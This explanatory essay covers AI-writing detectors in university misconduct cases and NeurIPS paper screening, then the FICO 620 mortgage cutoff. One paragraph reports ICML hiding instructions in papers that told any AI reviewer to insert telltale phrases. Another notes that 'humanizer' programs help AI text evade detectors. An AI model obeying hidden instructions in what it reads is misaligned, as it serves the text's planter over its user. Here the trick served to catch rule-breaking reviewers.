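Many universities have kept the score but forbidden staff to rely on it alone. The University at Buffalo told *The Buffalo News* in 2025 that instructors "must have additional evidence" of unauthorised AI use to meet its standard of proof. The newspaper's article, republished by GovTech as *University at Buffalo Students Protest Use of AI Detection Tool*, describes public health students whom the software flagged in their final course. One of them, Kelsey Auman, said the score was the only evidence the university showed her. She learned in April of flags going back to February, sent the professor her browser history, and was eventually cleared. Her petition to disable the detector gathered more than 1,100 signatures.

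Auman's account doesn't prove that Buffalo broke its rule. The article mentions discrepancies in the sources and citations in her work, which an instructor might have counted as additional evidence. Privacy law prevented the university from discussing her case. If such evidence existed, she evidently did not know it was part of the case against her, so she could not have answered it.

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a stricter rule than Buffalo's and much more trouble with it. Its *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, written soon after the detector arrived, told staff to treat the score as an initial flag and not as the sole evidence for an allegation. A fuller guide, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, required every referral to contain additional evidence. Yet Bergin (2025) writes in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*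 that emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicated that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

One paramedic student, whose essay had scored 84%, asked for the additional evidence. The university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice the university says it has ended. A nursing student's transcript read "results withheld" for the six months the university took to clear her, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate position.

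Internal ACU documents seen by the ABC recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but gave no total of her own. She said investigators dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If half of confirmed breaches did not involve AI, and all of those came from these 600 referrals, the university confirmed at most about 1,200 breaches. It dismissed about 1,500 referrals, which leaves more than 3,000 neither confirmed nor dismissed. Perhaps the university handled many of these as minor cases, or confirmed a different offence from the one alleged, or perhaps the internal documents are wrong.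 The 6,000 figure counts referrals, and nobody outside the university knows how many students were wrongly accused.

Broadley also said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the sole evidence. If so, the university applied its rule too late, because those cases should never have reached an investigator. Similarly, Washington State's review boards dismissed 33% of cases of alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 because a detector's output was the only evidence, according to a university figure cited in Mount Royal's advisory. Those students avoided a penalty, but they still had to go through a process that instructors had started on evidence already insufficient under university policy.

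Australian Catholic University switched off the indicator on 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot (*Turnitin AI Indicator tool*, 2025). Bergin reports that the university had known about problems with the indicator for more than a year. Students were still complaining online that September about being accused of using AI, so removing the score did not end the suspicion. Staff now have to base it on something else, which could be better evidence or just a feeling that the prose sounds wrong.

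### Evidence gathered after the flag

A university can formally comply with a rule that the score must not be the sole basis for a penalty by adding a second piece of evidence to the file. Usually someone looks for that evidence because of the score. This is fine in principle, since a flag is supposed to prompt a closer look, but the evidence supports a finding of misconduct only if it would have been harder to find had the student been innocent.

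At the university from the first section, 2% of 10,000 essays are AI-written. The detector flags 170 of the 200 AI-written essays and 98 honest ones. An investigator then checks the flagged essays for one further sign. The rates in this table are invented, but the differences between the signs are realistic.

| Further sign | AI-written essays showing it | Honest essays showing it | Chance that an essay showing it is AI-written |
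|---|---|---|---|
| None sought | 170 | 98 | 63% |
| Formulaic prose (90% of both groups) | 153 | 88 | 63% |
| Weak answers in a late interview (60% and 30%) | 102 | 29 | 78% |
| Invented references (30% and 1%) | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Formulaic prose adds no evidence beyond the AI-writing score, because the honest essays that were flagged were probably flagged for formulaic prose too. A panel that lists the score and the style separately counts the same evidence twice. ACU's guide, for instance, includes an "absence of typographical errors" among its signs of AI use, along with much better ones such as fabricated quotes. Weak interview answers are slight evidence of AI use, and invented references are close to conclusive, even though the investigator looked for them only because of the flag.

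The same was true in Dubai. The court's expert examined the references in the student's thesis long after the university had dismissed him, but they still counted as evidence because they would have been there whether or not anyone had run a detector. Such late evidence can support a finding, but it cannot show that the university had sufficient grounds when it made its decision.

Other evidence is easier to distort. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of case summaries in which panels looked beyond the score but still reached unsound decisions. The summaries don't show how often this happens, because the ombudsman receives few complaints about AI and chose which ones to publish.

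In the case of a student with autism, the panel read the essay and compared it with the student's earlier work rather than relying only on the software. But it did not share some of the comparison material with the student or properly consider the student's planning notes. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted then that no AI was involved. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

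An interview can go wrong in a similar way. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator describes a case in which a university called an international student to an oral examination, or viva, after Turnitin flagged their coursework. The university gave the student a zero for not understanding the work well enough. The student said the work was hard to remember because so much time had passed since submission. The examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment. Because the university relied on the viva alone, its decision formally satisfies a rule against relying only on the detector. But the score was the reason for the viva, and the viva could not distinguish a student who had used AI from one who had forgotten the material.

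In a third case, a student writing in a second language told the examiners about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel took this as an admission of translating and paraphrasing with AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator read the full transcript and found no such admission. The university had also not asked for drafts or notes, although it had committed to doing so in its own procedures. The Office accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person, so it upheld the complaint only in part.

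Mount Royal's working group thinks such misreadings are predictable. It argues that an instructor who has already seen a high score will more readily take formal vocabulary and tidy structure as signs of AI writing, even though AI models learned these features from human writing. The advisory cites no experiment that tests this on instructors. The synonym case fits the argument, but a careless panel might have made the same mistake without a score.

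Students accused of inventing references still need a fair hearing. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator also reports on a postgraduate student whose essay contained references that did not exist. The student blamed record-keeping errors across many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university treated the references as strong evidence of AI use and never explained why it rejected the student's account. After the Office raised concerns, the university offered to reconsider the case, and the student accepted. The account may or may not have been true, but it could be checked against the drafts, which a claim about prose style could not.

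The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note* sets out what a sound investigation needs. The university, not the student, has the burden of proof. Investigators should share the detector's report and all other evidence in advance, ask for notes and drafts, allow for the time since submission when they judge an interview, and give reasons for the finding and the penalty. Asking for drafts is fair as long as it gives students a way to clear themselves, but it is unfair to presume a student guilty for having kept none, because that shifts the burden of proof to the student.

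Checking an AI-writing score properly takes time that universities often don't pay for. The University of Melbourne says a Turnitin report alone is not enough for an allegation and staff must consider additional evidence. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the student magazine Farrago, a marker there says the university pays for 30 minutes per essay, while a real analysis of whether AI wrote it takes about two hours. The article also describes a student accused over a score above 50% and inconsistent referencing. The hearing took place four months after submission and lasted about five minutes. The only question was whether the student could think of a reason why the writing "might have come up as AI generated". The university dropped the case a week later. The student union's advocacy service says training and policy changes in 2025 have improved matters.

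*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) argues that UK universities should stop using detectors as primary evidence until independent tests have validated them, and should move towards staged submissions and oral defences. When a reader objected that take-home essays survive because they are cheap, Aformeziem agreed that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, and that this is why universities turned to detection software.

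## AI-writing detectors in scientific publishing

Several universities dropped Turnitin's detector because it could flag students' own writing as AI-generated. Some newer detectors make that mistake far less often. The AI research conference NeurIPS (2026) used one of them, Pangram, to reject 178 submissions, at least 77 of them on the score alone. If any AI-writing score is accurate enough to decide a case, Pangram's probably is. But a detector that almost never mistakes human prose for machine prose can still flag authors who used AI only in ways the rules allow.

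### How often detectors are wrong

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) describes a worry that many people still have about these tools. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found no sign of this bias. On essays from before ChatGPT, GPTZero had no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken English-language tests. By 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, a gap the researchers attribute to a real difference in AI use. A detector with similar false positive rates for two groups can therefore still flag one much more often if that group uses AI more.

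Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on AI-written passages of similar length and content. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before 2022. It also asked three language models to imitate particular authors' styles, giving them five real passages by each author.

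| Detector | Human passages flagged, 2025 | AI passages missed, 2025 | Human passages flagged, 2026 | Style imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The 2025 columns use a cutoff of 0.5 on each detector's scale, and the ranges cover four language models. RoBERTa's developers trained it on the output of the much older GPT-2. It is useless here because it flags nearly everything, and its results are a poor guide to other detectors.

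Pangram flagged no human passage in either test. With zero errors in 1,992 passages, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, and the 2025 test included news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés but no scientific papers. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS that predate ChatGPT. It flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02%.

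Detectors often miss AI writing, especially in science. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific style imitations, including 16 of the 33 that Google's Gemini wrote. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite PNAS abstracts, and Pangram missed most of the rewrites by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer. They found the same problem with their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, whose vocabulary differed sharply from that of the earlier models' rewrites. Used together, 23 detectors, one for each model version, caught almost all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts.

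A new model can therefore suddenly make a detector miss more AI writing, but it doesn't make the detector flag more human writing unless the detector's maker changes it in response.

### Flags on edited text

When a detector flags a recent text, the flag alone doesn't show whether the detector is right. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in four fields. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013–15. Pangram flagged 15% of the abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 9%, but some of those abstracts may have been written with AI, so these percentages are not false positive rates.

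Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. Greater use of AI in theology seems a more likely explanation than differences in vocabulary, though the data can't confirm it. Karr and colleagues find that abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tend to score higher, but theologians presumably used such vocabulary in 2013–15 too, when Pangram flagged none of their abstracts.

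The researchers then asked a language model to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones. People had done the research and written the original text for at least the older abstracts, and the model had changed only the wording. Karr and colleagues treat this editing as a stand-in for the help that guidelines allow. That comparison is debatable because their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human and did not limit the model to correcting grammar.

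These flags are correct under a ban on AI-written prose, but they are false accusations under a rule that lets authors polish their prose with AI. They occur at thousands of times the 0.02% rate for unedited PNAS abstracts.

If a result from Karr and colleagues holds, someone who generates a whole paper with AI and disguises it is less likely to be flagged than someone who openly polishes a paper with AI. After the team put the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program for disguising machine-written text, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found in 2025 that Pangram missed at most 5% of AI passages after a different humanizer, so the result depends heavily on the program and the date.

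### The policy cap

A detector's maker usually sets the default cutoff, and a score of 0.8 from one detector doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate an institution will tolerate. The institution sets the cap first, then finds the cutoff that keeps the detector within it on a relevant sample of human writing.

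Suppose a journal has 2,000 papers from before ChatGPT and sets a cap of 0.5%, which allows ten false positives. It scores all 2,000 papers, ranks them and places the cutoff between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, say at 0.60. A cap of 0.1% would allow only two and might push the cutoff up to 0.91. The journal then scores some papers it knows to be AI-written, and finds that 95% of them exceed the lower cutoff and 80% the higher one. If it receives 1,000 submissions and AI wrote 100 of them, it can expect these results:

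| Cap | Cutoff | Human papers wrongly flagged | AI papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 4.5 of 900 | 95 of 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.9 of 900 | 80 of 100 |

The stricter cap prevents 3.6 wrongful rejections but sends 15 more AI-written papers to reviewers, or about four for each rejection prevented. It is the better choice if the journal thinks a wrongful rejection is more than about four times as bad as sending an AI-written paper to reviewers.

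Whether a detector is usable can also depend on the cap on false positives. With a cap of 0.5%, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed less than 0.4% of AI passages, while GPTZero missed all of them. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 3%. It apparently gave about 14 human passages scores so high that any cutoff high enough to avoid flagging them flagged nothing. An institution also needs a large enough sample to check a strict cap. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but one error in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%.

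They suggest that a detector under a strict cap would rarely flag AI-assisted writing, but the results from Karr and colleagues count against this. At a cutoff of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts, which satisfies any cap, but it flagged most of the same abstracts after AI editing. An institution that allows such editing has to include edited papers in the sample it uses to set the cutoff, because otherwise the cap protects only authors who used no AI.

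### The NeurIPS screening

The rejected papers had been submitted to the NeurIPS Position Paper Track, which is for papers that argue for a view. Authors had to write their papers substantially themselves and could use AI in the final text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. In its policy, NeurIPS warned that violations could lead to rejection without review, but it did not mention a detector or a cutoff.

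Pangram splits a paper into passages, usually of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability exceeds 75%. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote some of the words.

With these settings, 273 of 969 submissions (28%) scored 100%. The track's chairs found this surprisingly high and ran the same test on other papers. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects reached 50%, and only 2% of a sample of 2026 submissions to another NeurIPS track scored 100%. These comparisons make it very unlikely that Pangram simply misclassifies academic prose as AI writing.

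The chairs then shortened the passages to about 100 words, so that a little AI text would not cause a long stretch of human writing to be flagged. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 43% to 13%. The change also made the screen easier to pass, and three of ten position papers that the chairs generated with ChatGPT now scored below 90%.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
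|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | Rejected unless authors proved compliance by 15 June | 123 |

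NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, without appeal, although the chairs left room for exceptions by saying this applied "under standard circumstances". The number rejected for their scores alone may actually be higher than 77, because about 123 papers scored at least 90% with the shorter passages. The chairs presumably counted some of these under the other conditions.

The chairs' statement does not describe anyone reading individual papers before rejection. They issued it before the June deadline, so it cannot show how many appeals succeeded or whether the chairs later reversed any of the 178 rejections.

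Some of the further conditions are hard to defend. Two papers could both score 85%, yet one would be denied an appeal because a co-author had a different paper rejected, even if that co-author wrote none of the text in question. The condition about declarations also has an odd effect, because an author who truthfully declared using no AI faced a cutoff of 50%, while one who admitted using AI faced a cutoff of at least 80%. This makes sense only if a score of 50% is strong evidence that the declaration is false. The test on the 2022 conference suggests that it is, for papers by people who used no AI.

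### What a high score proves about the rule

Pangram was unlikely to flag a paper written without AI. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate on PNAS abstracts has an upper bound of 0.11%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about one of the 969 submissions, even if all of them had been written without AI. Full papers differ from abstracts and the conference used its own cutoffs, but these differences are unlikely to raise the number of wrongful rejections from one to dozens. The chairs had much better evidence about false positives than the universities that relied on Turnitin.

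The conference's rule also suited a detector better than most university rules do. A misconduct panel usually has to show that a student cheated, whereas NeurIPS prohibited a kind of text, and Pangram assesses text. But copy-editing also changes the text, which complicates the assessment.

To check this, the chairs took 100-word passages from ten papers published in 2022 and had a language model process them in 12 ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged none of the passages that the model had edited in permissible ways, and it flagged the clearly impermissible ones. When the model completed a human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written 20% or less of the text.

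This is encouraging, but ten passages are too few to rule out a high false positive rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of properly copy-edited passages, it would still flag none in ten about 6% of the time. Suppose 300 of the submissions had received only permitted editing, and 5% of those crossed a cutoff for rejection. The conference would have rejected 15 papers that followed the rule, about 8% of the 178. Pangram's false positive rate on unedited writing doesn't show whether that 5% is realistic. The true figure may be much lower, because a paper crossed the higher cutoffs only if Pangram flagged at least 80% of its passages. But an author who edits one passage with AI will often edit the rest the same way, so false flags may cluster in the same paper.

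Karr and colleagues got less reassuring results than the chairs did in their own test. But Karr's team used a different language model, a slightly older version of Pangram and a prompt that invited more rewriting, so both findings may be right. If so, much depends on where copy-editing ends and rewriting begins. The chairs classed heavy line editing and translation as "borderline permissible".

The appeal procedure examined how authors had used AI, which the score did not measure. Authors had to supply a version history with one checkpoint from before they used AI and another from just after its largest edits. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substantive content and that they had checked the result. An author who wrote a full draft and had AI reword all of it might have won an appeal with a score of 85%, but could not have appealed with a score of 91%, even though the conduct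 was the same.

NeurIPS argued that the research community should not have to distinguish responsible from irresponsible use in borderline cases. Reviewers are volunteers, and when authors submit text they may not have checked, the reviewers have to check it. This is a good reason for a strict rule but a weaker one for refusing appeals, since the chairs had already offered to read up to 123 of these files, and reading another 178 would have been a lot of work but feasible.

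Having people read the papers for signs of AI would probably have added little. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, admissions officers identified AI-written essays better than chance, but far less accurately than the commercial detectors. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, they would have rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, though the labels used to check their ratings apparently came from GPTZero. Version histories are better evidence because they show how the text was written.

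The chairs deliberately made the score decisive and published their cutoffs, which most institutions in this position don't do. But they chose the cutoffs after seeing how the submissions scored. This prevented authors from rewording their drafts until they passed, as Indian doctoral candidates can with similarity scores, but it also meant that authors learned how much AI editing the conference would tolerate only after submitting. If the chairs had announced in advance that they would reject any paper scoring above 90%, whatever the reason for the score, a high score would itself have broken the rules, and authors could have decided whether to accept that condition.

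### Screening without automatic rejection

Another AI conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, caught rule-breakers without a detector. It requires authors to review other submissions and bans them from using AI to do it. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the organisers hid text in the papers they sent out, instructing any AI to include telltale phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected their papers. Such a phrase is hard to explain unless the reviewer gave the paper to an AI, which the rule prohibits. The method misses reviewers who notice and delete the phrase, and it can't be used to determine who wrote a submitted paper.

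Journals can also use a score as only one part of an editor's decision. Nakajima and Mizuno report that PNAS Nexus, a sister journal of PNAS, lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions, but they mention no cutoff or automatic penalty. An editor who is going to read the paper anyway can treat a high score as a reason to ask the authors how they wrote it.

Substack, a newsletter platform, made the AI-writing detector Pangram available to its readers in July 2026. Readers can scan any text of more than 100 words published since the launch, and only the person who requests a scan sees the result, according to Digital Trends' *Substack now lets you check if a post was written by AI*. Writers can scan their own drafts, describe how they work, and report scans they think are wrong. The descriptions of the feature include no penalty. LinkedIn, by contrast, has begun reducing the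 reach of posts it considers AI-generated.

According to Gazetteer SF's *Substack adds AI detection tool to its platform*, Substack's chief executive has acknowledged that Pangram can assess only the text, not whether the writer used AI elsewhere in the process. Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* argues that readers care whether a person meaningfully wrote the piece, and that AI involvement is only a proxy for this. The article compares Substack's feature to the "Made with AI" label that Meta put on a photograph of Mount Fuji in 2024 because the photographer had used an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin. The label was true in a sense, but it led people to think that the whole image was synthetic.

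A scan on Substack can still harm a writer, because the reader who requested it can post a screenshot. Writers can turn off scanning for a post, but readers then see a notice that detection is unavailable. Tech Trenches' *Substack's AI Detector* calls this "its own kind of verdict", since readers may assume that a writer who refuses a scan has something to hide.

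## The 620 credit-score cutoff in US mortgage lending

A credit score suits its purpose better than an AI-writing score, which can be accurate and still not show whether an author broke a rule. Mortgage lenders want to know whether an applicant will repay, and a credit score ranks applicants by roughly that. Even so, a threshold for extra care turned into a cutoff. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-chartered companies that buy mortgages from lenders, asked lenders to take extra care with applicants who scored below 620. Within two years many lenders were apparently refusing these applicants, and 620 later became a formal minimum. Fannie Mae dropped the minimum in November 2025, but only for loans that go through its automated system.

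### How odds become points

The standard score is the FICO score, named after its maker, Fair, Isaac and Company. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) explains that the score ranks people by their chance of a negative credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. The formula uses borrowing and repayment records from three credit bureaus and leaves out income and assets. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. Mortgages last much longer than two years, and Freddie Mac's researchers found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter over three to five years.

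Early scorecards were sheets of cardboard printed with points for the lender to add up, according to Poon (2017), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*. Adding works because each step in points multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor. Take an invented scale on which 620 means odds of 60 to 1 (60 borrowers repay for each one who defaults) and every 20 points double the odds:

score = 620 + 20 × log₂(odds / 60)

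A borrower with starting odds of 15 to 1 has 580 points on this scale. If a record without late payments multiplies the odds by four, it adds 40 points and brings the borrower to 620. If heavy credit-card debt halves the odds, it subtracts 20 points.

| Score (invented scale) | Odds of repayment | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.25% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.23% |
| 619 | about 58 to 1 | 1.70% |
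| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.64% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.83% |
| 660 | 240 to 1 | 0.41% |

Loans to borrowers who score 619 default only slightly more often than loans to those who score 620, with about six extra defaults in 10,000 loans. No lender could notice that difference in its own results, yet that one point could decide whether an application is approved.

The odds behind a real score also change with the economy. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, studied loans made from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Around a score of 620, about 23% of borrowers fell at least 61 days behind within three years, so the odds against falling that far behind were about 3 to 1. For many of these borrowers, the three years included the housing crash. Poon reproduces a Fair Isaac chart that also shows bad outcomes becoming more common between 2005 and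 2007. A score can therefore keep ranking borrowers correctly while the risk at each score rises. A lender that wanted to keep its risk constant would have had to raise its cutoff, but the cutoff stayed at 620.

### From closer scrutiny to a minimum

Lenders rarely used credit scores for mortgages before 1994. In July 1995 Freddie Mac sent them a letter, quoted by Bubb and Kaufman, that set out three levels of review.

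| FICO score | What Freddie Mac asked lenders to do |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | Carry out a basic review to confirm that the borrower is willing to repay |
| 620 to 660 | Review all aspects of the credit history |
| Below 620 | Be cautious, review the credit history in particular detail, and treat the score as a strong sign of insufficient willingness to repay unless there are extenuating circumstances |

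A lender could read the last instruction as a request to examine the application more closely or as advice to reject it. Fannie Mae adopted the same cutoffs soon afterwards. It did so because lenders had begun sending it loans that Freddie Mac had turned down, according to a passage from Poon that Bubb and Kaufman quote. In 1997 Fannie Mae called the risk below 620 "very high" but told underwriters, the staff who assess applications, that they could approve a loan if other strengths made up for the score. It stated that it set no minimum score.

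The year after Freddie Mac's letter, the Los Angeles Times' *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier* reported that lenders had apparently taken the cutoffs "as cast in stone" and were declining applicants below 620 if they planned to sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The article describes a memo in which David Andrukonis, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, told lenders that some of them might be treating 620 as a "line of acceptability". He wrote that a score of 610 could indicate a weak but acceptable record, that an applicant with 630 could be a bad risk, and that even 585 might be fine for someone refinancing a home with 30% equity.

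This is unusually direct evidence of hardening, because the company that had introduced the cutoff was complaining about how lenders used it. But neither the memo nor the article gives the number of refusals.

Lenders were cautious because their contracts obliged them to follow Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidance, and a lender that broke the rules risked a lawsuit or the loss of a major buyer. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported in 1995 that Freddie Mac was already using scores in its quality checks. Fannie Mae promised not to judge old loans by the new method, but only while lenders were getting used to it. A lender that refused an applicant with a score of 610 lost one sale, while a loan officer who approved the applicant had to document the reasons and might have to defend them later if the borrower defaulted.

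Software then spread the cutoff further. From 1995, lenders could enter an application into Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, which returned a recommendation such as "approve" or "refer", but never "reject". After an "approve", the lender usually made the loan without further inquiry. A "refer" led to manual underwriting, in which staff asked for more documents, weighed the applicant's explanations and sometimes held an interview.

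Both programs' estimates of default risk changed smoothly with the credit score, so one point made little difference. Bubb and Kaufman, relying partly on conversations with Freddie Mac executives, report that the programmers added separate rules on top of these estimates, including one for scores below 620. An applicant with 619 was therefore noticeably more likely to get a "refer" than an otherwise identical applicant with 620. As at Kentucky's 14 points, the jump was in the recommendation rather than the prediction.

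Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, and even then it allowed exceptions for some manually underwritten loans. Freddie Mac's *Additional requirements for Borrowers with usable Credit Scores* (2016) also set a minimum of 620. The formal rule came more than ten years after lenders had begun acting as if it existed. Keys and colleagues read the guidance the same way lenders did. They write that the two companies established 620 as a minimum in the mid-1990s, which the letters contradict.

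### How the score reached investors

Besides selling mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, banks bundled them into securities for private investors, who would never meet the borrowers and needed a common measure of what they were buying. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) traces how the FICO score came to fill that role. Fair Isaac had designed the score for credit cards and small loans. Freddie Mac adopted it to make prime lending (lending to borrowers with good credit) more consistent. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's then used it to assess mortgage securities that had no government-sponsored backer, and investors came to rely on it too.

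In Poon's account, this changed what a low score meant. Under "control-by-screening", lenders tried to identify bad risks and refuse them, so a subprime loan was one that should not have been made. Under "control-by-risk", lenders could treat borrowers with scores of 590 and 610 as different products and offer each a loan at a suitable price. Freddie Mac had wanted a better way to select prime borrowers, but investors could use the same scale to make fine distinctions among everyone else.

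Subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, and the share that lenders sold on as securities rose from under 30% to over 80% by 2006, according to industry figures cited by Keys and colleagues. Poon's account explains how strangers could agree on what a risky mortgage was worth, but she doesn't measure how much scores contributed to the growth. House prices and the supply of investment money also contributed.

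The 620 cutoff remained in use after lenders moved to graded prices. Two rating agencies, Fitch and Standard & Poor's, used it when estimating defaults on subprime loans. Keys and colleagues checked the lending rules of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders and found 620 in nearly all of them. One lender stated on its website that every loan with a credit score below 620 needed a second review, with "no exceptions", however strong the rest of the application.

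### More defaults on the better side of the line

Keys and colleagues reported in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010 that borrowers with a credit score of 620 defaulted more often than those with 619. If lenders had treated both groups alike, the borrowers with 620 should have defaulted very slightly less often. The study examined more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold as subprime securities. Its main results concern low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income.

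The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which measures how far outcomes jump at a cutoff. They fitted one smooth curve to the loans below 620 and another to those above it, then measured the gap between the curves at 620. Scores in the general population show no jump at 620, so any gap should come from how lenders or investors treated applicants.

The number of low-documentation loans roughly doubled at the cutoff, with a jump that ranged from 73% to 193% depending on the year and averaged about 110%. Loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years than loans just below it. The difference was roughly half a percentage point to one point, or 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%.

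As a rough illustration, suppose lenders made 100 loans at a score of 619, of which 5% defaulted within two years, and 210 at 620, of which 6% did. That is about 5 defaults in the first group and 13 in the second, so of the 110 extra loans at 620, about 8 defaulted and 102 did not. If equally many people wanted loans at both scores, about 110 people at 619 went without, and most of them would have kept up their payments for at least two years. Turning them all away would make financial sense only if a default cost the lender at least about 13 times what it earned on a good loan. A mortgage default could cost that much, but the same calculation would apply at 620, where lenders approved the extra loans.

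Hardening also affected applicants who met the 620 cutoff, although the usual concern is for people on the wrong side of a cutoff. An applicant with a score of 620 could get a loan that a lender would have refused after a closer look.

### The dispute over the cause

Keys and colleagues blamed securitisation, the practice of turning loans into securities for investors. They argued that investors preferred loans at 620 or above, so lenders expected those loans to be easier to sell. A lender that sells a loan passes on most of the risk of default, so it has less reason to check things an investor can't see, such as how secure the borrower's job is. They tested this on loans whose borrowers had fully documented their income and assets. The number of those loans jumped at 600 instead of 620, but defaults did not jump there. This fits the theory, since full documentation leaves less for a careless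 lender to miss.

Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders changed their behaviour at 620 because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. They also show why a sensible lender might use such a cutoff even if it kept every loan. A manual review costs about the same for any applicant but prevents more losses when the applicant is riskier, so above some score the review costs more than it saves.

Suppose, on the invented scale above, that a review costs $330, catches 40% of the applicants who would default and rejects no one who would repay. If each default costs $50,000, reviewing an applicant with a score of 619 prevents an expected loss of $339, and reviewing one with a score of 620 prevents $328. Under the expected-cost rule from the first section, the lender should review the first applicant and approve the second without a review. After the reviews, 1.02% of borrowers with a score of 619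 default, compared with 1.64% of those with 620. The lower-scoring borrowers default less often because the lender reviewed them, and loan sales play no part in this example.

The example explains the jump in defaults better than the jump in lending, because a review that accurate would reduce the number of loans by less than 1%. For the number of loans to halve, real lenders must have refused many people who would have repaid, or the extra demands must have driven those people away.

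The two explanations imply different patterns in the share of loans that lenders sell. If easier sales caused careless lending, that share should rise at 620. Keys and colleagues' main data covered only loans that had been sold, so they could show that the number of sold loans rose at 620 but not that the share did. For example, if a lender makes 100 loans at a score of 619 and sells 90, and makes 200 at 620 and sells 180, the number sold doubles but the share stays at 90%. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included the loans lenders kept.

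| Loans made 2003–2007 | Cutoff | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 620 | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 660 | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Too large for them ("jumbo") | 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Too large for them ("jumbo") | 660 | +3.2 points | No significant change |

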